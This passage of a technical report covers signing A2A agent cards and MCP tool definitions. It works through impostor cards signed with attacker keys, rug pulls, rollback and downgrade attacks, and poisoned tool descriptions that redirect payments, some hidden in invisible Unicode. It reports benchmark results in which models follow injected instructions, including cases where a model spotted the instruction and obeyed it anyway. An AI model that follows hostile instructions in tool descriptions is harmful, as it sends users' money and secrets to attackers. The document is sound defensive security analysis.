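2. Leave out fields that hold only a default value, such as the empty `extensions` list above. Required fields stay even if they are empty, and so do optional fields that the publisher set explicitly, such as `"streaming": false`.
3. Write the rest in the fixed form that RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, defines. It sorts the fields by name, removes spaces and line breaks between them, and allows only one way of writing each number and string.
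4. Create a header with the signing algorithm (`alg`) and an identifier for the key (`kid`). The header may also contain `jku`, the web address of a file with the publisher's public keys.
5. Encode the header and the canonical card in base64url, a way of writing any bytes as plain characters, and join the two with a full stop.
6. Sign the joined text with the private key.
7. Add the encoded header and the signature to the card's `signatures` field.

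The last four steps follow RFC 7515, which defines the JSON Web Signature (JWS). For the supplier's card, step 3 produces the following text (a single line in reality):

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},
"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],
"defaultOutputModes":["text/plain"],
"description":"Settles invoice disputes",
"name":"Invoice Agent",
"skills":[{"description":"Checks a disputed amount",
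"id":"dispute","name":"Dispute an invoice",
"tags":["invoices"]}],
"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC",
"protocolVersion":"1.0",
"url":"https://agent.supplier.example/a2a"}],
"version":"1.0.0"}
```

The supplier's header might be:

```json
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"supplier-2026",
 "jku":"https://supplier.example/agent-keys.json"}
```

ES256 is an elliptic-curve signature over a SHA-256 hash. After step 5, the text to be signed starts with `eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs`, which encodes the beginning of the header. The encoded card follows the full stop and starts with `eyJjYXBhYmlsaXRpZXMi`.

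To verify the card, the client prepares the card it received in the same way, puts the received header in front, finds the public key and checks the signature. The result depends on what happened to the card on the way:

| Change to the signed card | Canonical text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| A registry moves `version` to the top and changes the line breaks | Same | Valid |
| An attacker changes the endpoint to `https://agent.supp1ier.example/a2a` | Different | Invalid |
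| Someone changes the order of two endpoints in the list | Different, because RFC 8785 sorts fields but not lists | Invalid |

Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0* notes that the usual JSON libraries for Rust and Python order fields differently, so without step 3, unaltered cards would fail verification too.

Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. The specification's short list of signing steps includes removing properties with default values, but the exceptions are in an earlier subsection. A developer who follows only the list would drop `"streaming": false` and reject the supplier's genuine card. Servers can also invalidate their own signatures by changing a card after signing it. AG2's server software sets some capability fields itself, and it won't start with a signed card if setting them would alter the signed content.

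### What is optional

The specification uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations that a developer may depart from with good reason, and MAY for free choices.

| Action | Word in the specification |
|---|---|
| Provide an agent card | MUST |
| Sign the card | MAY |
| Canonicalize the card before signing | MUST |
| Include `jku` in the header | MAY |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | SHOULD |
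| Fetch public keys over a secure channel | SHOULD |
| Keep a store of trusted keys for known providers | MAY |
| Refuse expired or revoked keys | MUST NOT use them |
| Check the server's TLS certificate | SHOULD |

Signing is optional in A2A 1.0, so a supplier that publishes an unsigned card still complies with the specification. This was still the case on 2 November 2026, the date on which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites it.

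That work and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* both describe the recommendation to clients as verifying signatures when they are present. A client that does only this will accept an unsigned card, so an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the `signatures` field. The wording in the table is stronger because a client that follows it won't trust an unsigned card, which has no signature to verify.

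#### The official software kits

The A2A project's Python and JavaScript kits do not verify cards by default. The developer sokoliva added signing and verification to the Python kit in December 2025 (*feat*, 2025). The function that fetches a card now accepts an optional verifier, and without one it does not verify the card. The JavaScript kit has a similar option. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that both kits contain the necessary parts but developers have to connect them. He advises starting with verification on the client.

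Once a developer adds the Python verifier, it rejects unsigned cards. AG2 also applies the verifier to cards from a cache or registry, and to the extended card, a more detailed version that some agents provide after the client logs in. The extended card replaces the public one, so a client that checked only the public card could use an unverified endpoint.

In Zeph, an agent program written in Rust, signature checking is an optional feature. One Google Cloud interface uses a trimmed card whose five fields, listed in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, don't include `signatures`. A client that receives only this version can't verify the original signature, because several of the signed fields are also missing.

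### Example – an impostor with a valid signature

An attacker copies the supplier's card and changes only the endpoint. According to Ghumare, the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing. The attacker doesn't have the supplier's private key, so they generate a new key pair, publish the public key on their own website and put the key's address in `jku`. They then sign the card with the new private key and list it in a registry under the supplier's name.

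The finance agent finds the card and reads the URL in `jku`. It downloads the thief's public key from that URL over HTTPS, from a website with a valid certificate, and canonicalizes the card. The signature is valid because the thief made it with the matching private key. The agent has followed the verification procedure correctly, so it accepts the card and sends the company's invoices to the thief.

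If the supplier had sent its public key to the company when they signed their contract, the client could have used that key instead, and the thief's card would have failed verification.

The specification lets a client find the key through `kid` and `jku` or take it from a store of trusted keys. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies 11 weaknesses in the specification, including a "JWS Key Trust Model Gap". For a related problem, false claims about skills, the paper proposes that clients take keys only from sources they have configured in advance and never trust a `jku` address in a card. AG2's example code does something similar for the card itself, returning one fixed public key whatever address the card contains.

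The same problem can affect other signed identity files. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity document that contains an agent's public keys and a signature. The paper claims that the signature reveals tampering even if an intruder controls the website, but this works only if the client already knows the key.

### What a trust policy must add

Finding a key is not a reason to trust it. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records from AI services, makes the verifier responsible for deciding which issuers to accept, for example through a list or a rule that the issuer must match the address of the service. For the supplier, the finance agent's policy might look like this:

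| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accepted key | `supplier-2026`, received with the contract |
| Source of new keys | `https://supplier.example/agent-keys.json`, whatever the card's `jku` contains |
| Permitted endpoints | Hosts under `supplier.example` |
| Algorithm | ES256 |
| Maximum age | Fetch the card and the keys again after 24 hours |
| If a check fails | Reject the card and tell an administrator |

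A fixed address for new keys stops the thief in the example, but not an intruder who controls the supplier's website. For high-value work, the company can confirm a new key by phone before accepting it.

#### Algorithms

The client should decide which signing algorithms to accept, rather than rely on the one named in the card. Some JWS algorithms use one shared secret for both signing and checking. If a badly written client accepts such an algorithm and uses the supplier's public key as the secret, anyone with that public key can forge a signature that passes the check. An automated reviewer raised this risk, known as algorithm confusion, when sokoliva submitted the Python code, and the kit's verifier now takes a list of permitted algorithms.

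A permitted algorithm doesn't protect a signature if the private key is exposed. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which describes the checks in a website audit tool, includes a test for signing keys copied from the examples in internet standards. The private keys in those examples are public, so anyone can sign with them.

#### Replacement and revocation

To replace a key without interruption, the supplier can sign the same card with both the old key and the new one. The Python verifier accepts the card if either signature is valid. But if someone has stolen the old key, cards they sign with it will also pass at any client that still accepts that key.

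Clients must not use revoked keys, but the specification's signing rules don't explain how clients find out that a key has been revoked. The supplier can remove the key from its published file, which clients will detect if they download the file regularly but not if they have stored the key permanently. Caching delays detection further because the specification encourages clients to keep cards for as long as the server allows.

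Revoking a key also affects every card that the supplier signed with it. The supplier has no standard way to withdraw a single card, and cards have no expiry date, unlike the identity documents in *AIP*. Suppose the supplier moves its agent to a new domain and lets the old one lapse. A thief registers the old domain, obtains a certificate for it and gives the old card to a registry. The signature is genuine, the key is still in use and the TLS connection works, so a client that uses the old card connects to the thief. A client can prevent this by rejecting any card older than the newest version it has accepted, or by always fetching the card from the supplier's current domain.

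### From the card to the live connection

A signed card shows which endpoint the signer listed, but not who runs it. The signer may have hired a contractor to operate the agent, and a dishonest company can sign a card that lists a bank's endpoint without the bank's knowledge. A client could then mistake the bank's agent for the signer's.

The TLS certificate supplies part of the missing evidence. The client takes the host name from the signed card, connects to that host and checks that the server has a valid certificate for the name. If the policy also accepts the supplier's key only on cards for hosts under `supplier.example`, the client has linked the signer, the endpoint and the server.

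AG2 points out that the signature, unlike TLS protection, stays with the card, so a client can still check a card that came through a registry or a cache.

#### What mutual TLS adds

Mutual TLS mainly protects the supplier, because it lets the supplier's agent check who is calling. The company gains more by accepting only certificates from the supplier's private certificate authority for this endpoint. The thief who holds the lapsed domain could get a certificate from a public authority, but not from the supplier's private one.

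| Attack | Card signature, with a key the client already trusts | Ordinary TLS | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registry changes the endpoint in the card | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it if the new server accepts any client |
| Someone on the network redirects traffic for the real endpoint | Does not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A stranger calls the supplier's agent as "finance-agent" | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it, if the server requires a certificate |
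| An intruder takes over the supplier's server | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

A signed card can list mutual TLS as an authentication method, and an attacker can't remove that entry without invalidating the signature. But the server still has to enforce mutual TLS. The card of the software project Bernstein, for instance, lists it only as a placeholder for later use.

#### Using one key for the card and the endpoint

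A2A's signing rules don't connect the key that signs a card with the key in the server's certificate. The two companies could agree to put the certificate's fingerprint in the card, but the supplier would then have to sign a new card whenever it changed the certificate.

Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes another method. The operator publishes the endpoint's address and a public key in the domain name system (DNS), and the endpoint uses an HTTP message signature to prove that it has the matching private key. The proof doesn't authenticate a user, authorise an action or describe what the agent can do.

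If the supplier also used this key to sign its cards, a client could confirm that the endpoint holds the signer's key. But the running server would then need access to the private key, and an intruder on that server could use it to sign new cards. AG2 advises keeping the card-signing key out of the serving process where possible, for example in a separate key management service. For most companies, separate keys and a strict list of permitted endpoints are probably better.

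### Claims that the signature does not check

An agent at the right endpoint may still lack the skills on its card. Lotfi and colleagues assumed that everyone used all optional protections, including signing, and found that a dishonest agent could still advertise a false skill, receive confidential data for the task and return invented results, because the protocol has no way to verify a skill. They suggest that a third party could test the skill and sign a statement about it, although this wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves later.

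The descriptions on a card can also influence the client's model directly. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people reviewed each card and together classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included an instruction that the agent "should be the top recommendation", and its publisher could sign a card containing that text.

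The same researchers tested whether language models could detect such text before a client used the card. They planted attacks in copies of real cards and gave nine models the same instructions. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unaltered cards, while Mistral Nemo, a small open model, detected 33.7%. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 found 89.3% of those that the reviewers distrusted and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. A company could use such a check to decide which cards a person should read, but letting the model approve an agent that handles payments would be risky.

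## Signed tool definitions for the Model Context Protocol

MCP tool definitions have no field for signatures, whereas A2A agent cards have an optional one. When the finance agent's client connects to the supplier's server, it can check the server's certificate, but it can't check who wrote the description of `get_invoice` or whether someone has changed it on the server.

### How an approved tool can change

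Since the July 2026 version of MCP, a server's response to `tools/list`, the request for its tool definitions, has included two caching fields. `ttlMs` sets how long the client can use its copy before requesting the list again, and `cacheScope` determines whether shared proxies may also store the list.

If the supplier changes `get_invoice`, the client doesn't get the new definition until it fetches the list again. It can subscribe to change notices, but it then relies on the server to send them.

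MCP identifies a tool by its name. The provider can keep the name and change everything else, often for a good reason such as adding an optional input. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that clients often record a user's approval by name and typically don't check the complete definition again before each call. A provider can therefore offer a harmless tool, wait for users to approve it and then make it harmful, which is called a rug pull. The change may be in the definition, which the client receives, or in the code behind it, which a remote server never sends.

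The Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July 2026 does not include signatures for tool definitions. In late November 2026, no accepted or final proposal on the protocol's list mentioned them in its title.

TLS protects the list of tool definitions on each connection, but if a shared proxy stores the list and passes it on, the client has no evidence that the proxy left the definitions unchanged. A signature on each definition would provide that evidence.

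### ETDI

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to MCP in which the provider signs each tool definition. The signature covers:

- the tool's name and description
- the schemas of its inputs and outputs
- a version number
- the permissions that the tool needs
- optionally, a hash of the tool's interface contract.

A signed definition of the supplier's tool might look like this (the field names are only for illustration):

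```json
{
  "content": {
    "id": "get_invoice",
    "description": "Returns the amount and bank account",
    "version": "1.2.0",
    "inputSchema": { "type": "object" },
    "outputSchema": { "type": "object" },
    "permissions": ["invoices:read"],
    "contractHash": "9f3ac1..."
  },
  "signature": "MEUCIQDx..."
}
```

The client needs the tool provider's public key, which could come with the AI application, from a registry of trusted keys or through a certificate authority. In a variant of ETDI, an identity provider issues a signed OAuth token that names the tool and its version. The client then has to trust a few identity providers instead of keeping a key for every tool provider.

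#### What the client checks

The client verifies the definition before it shows the tool to the user or the model. Bhatt and colleagues set out the procedure in pseudocode. It compares the definition with the version that the user last approved:

| Definition received | Client's response |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| Valid signature, tool not seen before | Asks the user to approve it |
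| Same version, same content | Accepts it without asking |
| Same version, changed content | Logs tampering and asks the user to approve it again |
| Newer version | Asks the user to approve it |
| Older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to a policy, which can allow, warn or block |

If the client accepts the definition, it stores the tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

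The log entry about tampering is misleading, because the client has already found the signature valid. Someone with the provider's key must have signed two different definitions under the same version number. ETDI requires a new version for every change, so rejecting the tool would be safer than asking a clerk who probably can't tell what went wrong.

The procedure also doesn't store which key signed the approved definition. Suppose the client trusts both the supplier and another toolmaker. The other toolmaker could sign its own `get_invoice` with a higher version number, and the clerk would see it as an update to the supplier's tool. The pseudocode is simplified, and a real client could prevent this by storing the key with the approval.

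#### The interface contract

An interface contract is a file, for example in the OpenAPI format, that lists the requests a service accepts and the responses it returns. If the supplier adds a request that deletes invoices, the contract and its hash change. The definition then needs a new version, and the client asks the user for approval again.

However, the provider supplies this hash, so a dishonest provider can change the contract and leave the old hash in the definition. The client will notice only if it can download the current contract and hash it. The contract also doesn't describe what the code does with a request after accepting it.

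### Example – the wallpaper tool

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with a tool named "Daily Wallpaper". Version 1.0 downloads a picture and sets it as the desktop background. The user grants it internet access and permission to change the wallpaper.

Weeks later, the provider or an intruder on its server changes the code but leaves the version number at 1.0. The tool now also searches the user's Documents folder for files with financial keywords and uploads them.

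If the provider had used ETDI from the start, and left the definition alone when the code changed, the client's checks would give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid |
| Version | 1.0, as approved |
| Hash of the definition | Same |
| Hash of the interface contract | Same, because the tool takes the same inputs and returns the same answers |
| Question to the user | None |

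Bhatt and colleagues identify changeable server code as the fundamental issue behind rug pulls, but an ETDI signature covers only the tool's definition. ETDI therefore detects a provider's changes to the description, schemas or permissions, but not the attack in the paper's own example.

The list of permissions would help if something enforced it. At least part of the tool has to run on the user's computer to read the Documents folder, and the operating system could restrict that part to the internet and the wallpaper setting. OAuth permissions don't restrict it this way, because a program running under the user's account can open the files without a token. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine, a separate service that permits or refuses each action. They acknowledge that it works only if tools can't bypass it.

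Before starting a local tool, the client can also check that the hash of the tool's program file matches the approved hash. It can't do this for a remote server, because it doesn't receive the server's program file.

#### A remote server with a valid definition

Suppose an intruder changes the supplier's server so that `get_invoice` returns the intruder's account number. The tool still returns an amount and a bank account, so its name, description and schemas are still accurate. The definition's signature is valid, and the company pays the intruder.

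Assay (2026), a project with its own format for signing MCP tools, describes the same limit in a plan for recording hashes of tool definitions. According to the plan, such a hash adds no "implementation truth".

Some servers have hardware that can sign a report of the software they have loaded (remote attestation). The company would still need to know which software returns the right account numbers. For an invoice tool, comparing each account number with the one on file is probably more practical.

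### Example – a copied definition

ETDI is also meant to stop impostor tools. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attacker who copies the name, description and schema of a tool called "SecureDocs Scanner" and claims that the copy comes from the same provider, TrustedSoft Inc. They call this tool poisoning, although most writers use the term for malicious instructions in a tool's description.

The attacker can't sign a changed definition with TrustedSoft's key, but they can copy the complete original with its signature and offer it from their own server. The signature is still valid there because the listed fields don't include the server's address. The user's documents then go to the attacker.

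As with agent cards, the client needs a rule that accepts TrustedSoft's key only for TrustedSoft's own servers. The provider could also include the server's address in the signed definition.

### Rollback to an old version

An old tool definition, like an old agent card, still has a valid signature after the provider publishes a new one. Suppose version 1.2.0 of `get_invoice` has an optional field for an email address, and the server sends a copy of the invoice to that address. The supplier removes the field from version 1.3.0 because misled agents have been sending invoices to strangers, but its server still accepts the field so that older clients keep working.

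An intruder who controls a proxy replaces the new definition with the old one. The signature check passes, and the model can use the email field again.

ETDI's response to an older version depends on the client's policy. If that policy is only to warn, the procedure then stores version 1.2.0 as the approved version, replacing 1.3.0. At the next check, the old definition matches the stored one and passes without a warning.

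A client can prevent this by recording the highest version it has approved and rejecting anything lower. It must compare versions numerically, part by part, because alphabetical order puts 1.10.0 before 1.9.0. If the supplier wants to return to the old definition, it can sign the same content again as version 1.3.1.

This record doesn't protect a newly installed client, which has never seen version 1.3.0 and would present version 1.2.0 to the clerk as a new tool. The supplier could sign a statement of the current version every day, with an expiry date. Clients would then reject any definition without an unexpired statement.

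### Signing each request

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs the agent's tool requests rather than the tool definitions. Each manifest describes a single call and contains the request as the user sees it, the details for running it (such as the tool, the model and the permitted access) and a timestamp.

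The system has six stages:

1. Create the manifest from the model's output and write it in a fixed form.
2. Check it against the organisation's rules, and sign it only if it meets all of them. A hardware security module holds the private key, so the model has no access to it.
3. Verify the signature before the tool runs.
4. Add the accepted manifest to a log.
5. Export evidence for auditors, including a hash of the tool's output.
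6. Record how long the checks and the call took.

The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the entries in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With 50,000 entries, an auditor who has the root needs about 16 other hashes to confirm that an entry is in the log. Deleting or changing an entry changes the root, but this is useful only if the auditor keeps a copy of the earlier root elsewhere.

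#### The experiment

Jamshidi and colleagues ran the system with up to 50,000 artificial manifests, using requests from three language models. The number of processed requests rose almost in proportion to the workload, while total execution time grew more slowly. They report that verification takes at most 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices (small computers outside a data centre), but do not describe a test on such a device. In four simulated settings, average verification times ranged from 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds.

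They also inserted invalid requests, most of which the system rejected:

| Setting | Invalid request | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Repeated request that had expired | 99.2% |
| Finance | Request for more access than the rules allow | 98.7% |
| Document search | Changed tool identifier | 99.4% |
| Several agents | Changed hidden details | 98.9% |

At a rejection rate of 98.7%, 13 out of 1,000 unauthorised requests get through.

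#### Why some invalid requests passed

The system accepted 0.6% of the requests with a changed tool identifier, which the signature check was supposed to catch. Jamshidi and colleagues do not explain why. Chance forgeries cannot be the reason, because at a common security level an attacker would need around 10^38 attempts to forge a signature, and there were only 50,000 manifests.

The likely causes are more ordinary. The software may have had a bug, some requests may have changed before the system signed them, or the test may have miscounted some requests.

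A further test, in which Jamshidi and colleagues switched off one part of the system at a time, gives some indication of how much each part contributes:

| System | Invalid requests accepted | Repeated requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| Without the timestamp check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% |
| Without the fixed form | 6.7% | 95.2% |

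Signing and timestamps clearly make a large difference. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. The system accepted more than twice as many invalid requests without the log, although it writes to the log only after accepting a request. The paper's list of settings has "Specify number of independent runs" where the number should be, so readers can't judge how much of the smaller differences is random variation.

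Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, whatever the size of the workload. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute many failures to delays in distributing information about revoked keys. They do not report how many valid requests the system rejected. That number matters to a company that pays suppliers through such a system, because a payment stops whenever a check fails.

#### The limit on successful attacks

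Jamshidi and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the probability of a successful attack:

P ≤ 2^-λ + ε/T + 2^-κ

The first term is the chance of forging a signature, and the last is the chance of changing a manifest or the log without detection. When λ and κ are both 128, each is about 3 × 10^-39, which is negligible.

The middle term is the risk from repeated requests. T is how long a manifest is valid, and ε is the timing uncertainty from inaccurate clocks and delays. If ε is 2 seconds and T is 300 seconds, the term is 2/300, or about 0.67%, which is almost all of the calculated risk.

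According to this formula, a longer validity period makes the system safer:

| Validity period (T) | ε/T, with ε = 2 seconds | Time for which a copied request can still pass the timestamp check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6.7% | Up to 32 seconds |
| 300 seconds | 0.67% | Up to about 5 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 0.056% | Up to about an hour |

The term ε/T is the uncertain time around expiry divided by the whole validity period, so it shrinks as the period grows. But a thief who copies a payment request can resend it at any time before it expires, and a longer period gives the thief more time to do so. The term is therefore a poor measure of the risk from repeated requests.

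The verifier can prevent this by keeping a record of each manifest until it expires and rejecting duplicates. The description of the system's rules includes only a timestamp check, but the test of repeated requests also involved the manifest's hash.

#### What the system does not protect against

The threat model excludes:

- insiders
- a fully compromised program running the model
- dishonest verification servers and auditors
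- theft of the signing key from the hardware module.

It also excludes the model's reasoning. If a fake email persuades the finance agent to pay a thief, and the company's rules allow the payment, the system signs the request and the log correctly records a payment that nobody at the company wanted.

### MCPS

MCPS, short for "MCP Secure", combines signed tool definitions with signed messages. Sharif (2026) submitted it to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in March 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, and its publication doesn't mean the IETF supports it. In May 2026, the IETF's page for the draft showed no responsible area director, the official who would guide it through the standards process. Sharif published a second version on 21 August 2026, and it expires on 22 February 2027.

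#### Passports and signed messages

Each client and server has a passport, a signed file that links its public key to a name and a server address. A trust authority, which any organisation can run, issues the passport, much as a certificate authority issues a certificate. A client's passport must contain the address of the server it connects to, so the finance agent needs a separate passport for each supplier.

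The sender signs every message. The signature covers a hash of the message, the identifier of the sender's passport, the time and a random nonce. By default, the receiver rejects messages more than 5 minutes old, with an extra minute allowed for inaccurate clocks. It also stores the nonces it has seen during this time, so a thief can't repeat a payment request before it expires. A server that receives 100 messages per second has to store about 36,000 nonces, which is easily manageable.

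If the supplier's server signs a message containing a false account number, the company can later prove that the message came from the holder of the server's key.

#### Signed definitions

A tool's author signs the tool's name, description and input schema, along with the address of the author's server. The client stores a hash of these fields when it first receives them. If the hash changes later, the client can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the new definition.

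The signature does not cover the full tool object, although the draft describes it that way. The server can change the output schema or the tool's annotations without affecting the hash, so it can, for example, describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. The definition has no version number, and the signing date is outside the signed fields, so an attacker can put today's date on an old definition. An existing client will detect that the hash has changed, but not that the definition is older than the one it has. A new client will accept the old definition as its starting point.

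Unlike ETDI, MCPS has a defence against copied definitions. If the author included the server's address, the client can compare it with the address it connected to. However, the author may leave the address out, and the draft only recommends the comparison.

| Attack | ETDI | Signed requests (Jamshidi and colleagues) | MCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the description | Asks the user | Does not check | Alerts the user or rejects the tool, unless set to accept changes |
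| The provider changes only the server's code | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| An impostor copies a signed definition | Does not detect it | Does not check | Detects it if the author signed the address and the client checks it |
| A proxy sends an old definition to an existing client | Detects it, but may allow it | Does not check | Detects a change, but not that the definition is old |
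| A thief repeats a request within its validity period | Does not check | Unclear | Rejects it |

Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) describes a simpler format for signing definitions only. A client can check them without a network connection if it has a trusted key. It may accept a key that comes with the definition only if the policy explicitly allows this.

#### Trust levels

MCPS has five trust levels. Each level adds to the requirements of the one before it:

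| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L0 | No verification, as in ordinary MCP |
| L1 | Signed messages, with a passport from any trust authority |
| L2 | A passport from an authority that the receiver trusts |
| L3 | Valid signatures on tool definitions, and proof that the passport holder controls the address |
| L4 | Authentication of both sides, a current check for revoked passports, and a security audit by the authority |

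Signed definitions are required only at L3 and above. If a definition changes, the client by default alerts the user at L1 and L2 and rejects the tool at L3 and L4.

It isn't clear what L1 adds. Under other rules in the draft, a passport counts as L0 unless its chain of issuers leads to an authority that the receiver trusts, and a passport with such a chain already meets the requirement for L2.

#### When one side does not support MCPS

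A server without MCPS ignores the extra field in the client's messages. If the server doesn't announce support for MCPS, the client continues at L0, with no verification, or disconnects if its minimum level is set higher. A server can also set a minimum level.

An attacker who controls a proxy can exploit this by deleting the announcements in both directions. The client and server then each treat the other as lacking MCPS support, even though both have it. The draft tries to prevent such downgrades by having both sides sign a hash of the opening messages. But they sign it only after agreeing to use MCPS, so the hash doesn't help if the attacker has deleted the announcements. The finance agent is protected only if the company sets a minimum level above L0 for this supplier. The minimum must be L3 if the company wants signed definitions.

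Under the March version of MCPS, programs make these announcements in MCP's `initialize` exchange, which the July version of MCP removed. Two programs that use only the current version of MCP therefore can't agree to use MCPS this way.

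## Hostile instructions in a validly signed tool description

ETDI and MCPS, the two proposals for signed tool definitions, can detect changes made to a description after its author signed it, but not hostile instructions that the author wrote before signing. Such instructions are the usual form of tool poisoning.

### Example – a signed currency converter

The finance agent has to pay some invoices in dollars, so the company adds a currency converter from a small developer. The converter works, but its description includes an instruction for the model to send supplier payments to a different account. The developer signs the definition.

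The company's client finds the developer's key on its list of accepted signers and verifies the signature, which shows that the description is the one the developer signed. The application therefore puts the description into the model's context, next to the clerk's request to pay invoice 4471. The model can't reliably tell the description's instructions from the clerk's. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that language models process operator instructions, user requests and outside text as a single stream of tokens, and that nobody can reliably mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

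If the application told the model that the description had a valid signature, this would only add more text to the stream. It might even make the model more likely to follow the hostile sentence.

The model calls the ledger plugin with the thief's account number, and the plugin makes the payment, which it has permission to do. Restricting the converter's permissions would not have helped, because the model never calls the converter.

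### The MCPTox benchmark

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow such descriptions, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test case combined an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool, whose description they wrote with the help of language models and checked by hand. They gave the model this description along with the server's genuine tools and recorded which tool it called. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful action.

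*MCPTox* reports 1,348 test cases in the paper's abstract, but the three attack types in its table add up to 1,497, which is also the figure in the conference abstract.

| What the poisoned description makes the model do | Test cases | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call a different tool when the user asks for the poisoned tool's function | 224 | 36.7% |
| Make an extra harmful call when the user asks for something related | 548 | 26.7% |
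| Make the call the user wanted, but with a changed detail, such as the recipient | 725 | 46.7% |

The changed account number in the example belongs in the last row. Wang and colleagues think these attacks are harder for a model to detect because the call still matches the user's request.

The benchmark's 20 "agents" are 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, four of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable, raising the rate for Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%.

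Models rarely recognised the attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the hostile text.

### Results for 2026 models

Some newer models are much better at this. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, including several from that year. They tried 45 attacks on each model through 11 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and through a baseline without a framework. The agents had working tools and access to a planted secret, and the researchers ran a server that recorded any data sent to it.

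| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Across all models, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. Most of these successes were tool calls that served the attacker's purpose. The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 of 2,113 cases. In many of the other cases, it could not have reached the server because the attack used a dummy tool that sent nothing.

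Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. But in 4 of the 10 attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the hostile instruction and then followed it anyway.

These rates can't be compared directly with those from MCPTox, which used different attacks and a different measure of success. The low rates may also understate the risk, because Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques and acknowledge that some models may have seen similar ones in training. A thief who writes a new description for one company might succeed more often.

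None of the frameworks checked the content of descriptions. The researchers built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

Signatures would not have changed these results, because the researchers wrote the poisoned descriptions and could have signed them.

### What the approval screen does not show

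An application can ask the clerk to approve a tool before its first use. The clerk can judge only the text on the screen, but the model may receive more text than that.

In July 2026, Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight ways for a malicious server to get text to a model. The text was in tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names or error messages, or in a definition that changed after approval. A test client and server exchanged real MCP messages, and the client recorded the answers to four questions:

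| Question | Techniques for which the answer was yes |
|---|---|
| Does the text reach the model's context? | 8 of 8 |
| Does it get past a simple keyword filter? | 4 of 8 |
| Is it missing from the approval screen? | 1 of 8 |
| Does MCP require the user to approve the tool again? | 0 of 8 |

The text missing from the approval screen used characters that the screen doesn't display but the model still receives. This technique also got past the filter. The last row is less significant than it looks, because only one of the eight techniques changes a definition after approval.

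Rashidi repeated the test with three server implementations and got the same results each time. Two are the low-level and high-level interfaces of MCP's official Python kit. The third is a separate package that uses the kit's message formats, so the three are not fully independent. All three are server software, while the approval screen is part of the client.

The study tested a simulated approval screen that removes invisible characters, not the screen of any actual product. It therefore shows what can happen in a client with such a screen, but not how many clients have one. Rashidi did not know of any mainstream client that visibly marks these characters.

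The test did not include a language model either, so it can't show whether a model would follow the hidden text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks with invisible characters failed all 209 times, though the two studies may not have used the same characters.

#### One approval, two texts

Suppose the approval screen shows "Converts currencies", but the description also contains a hidden sentence about supplier payments. The developer's signature covers both. When the clerk approves the visible text, the client stores a hash of the complete definition, so the hidden sentence also counts as approved. If the developer later removed it, the client would report a suspicious change.

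Invisible characters are only one cause of this problem. An application may show only a tool's name, cut off a long description or leave out the descriptions of the tool's inputs. The clerk may also be unable to read the language the description is written in. One group of attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study used Chinese or German text, and 66.0% of them succeeded.

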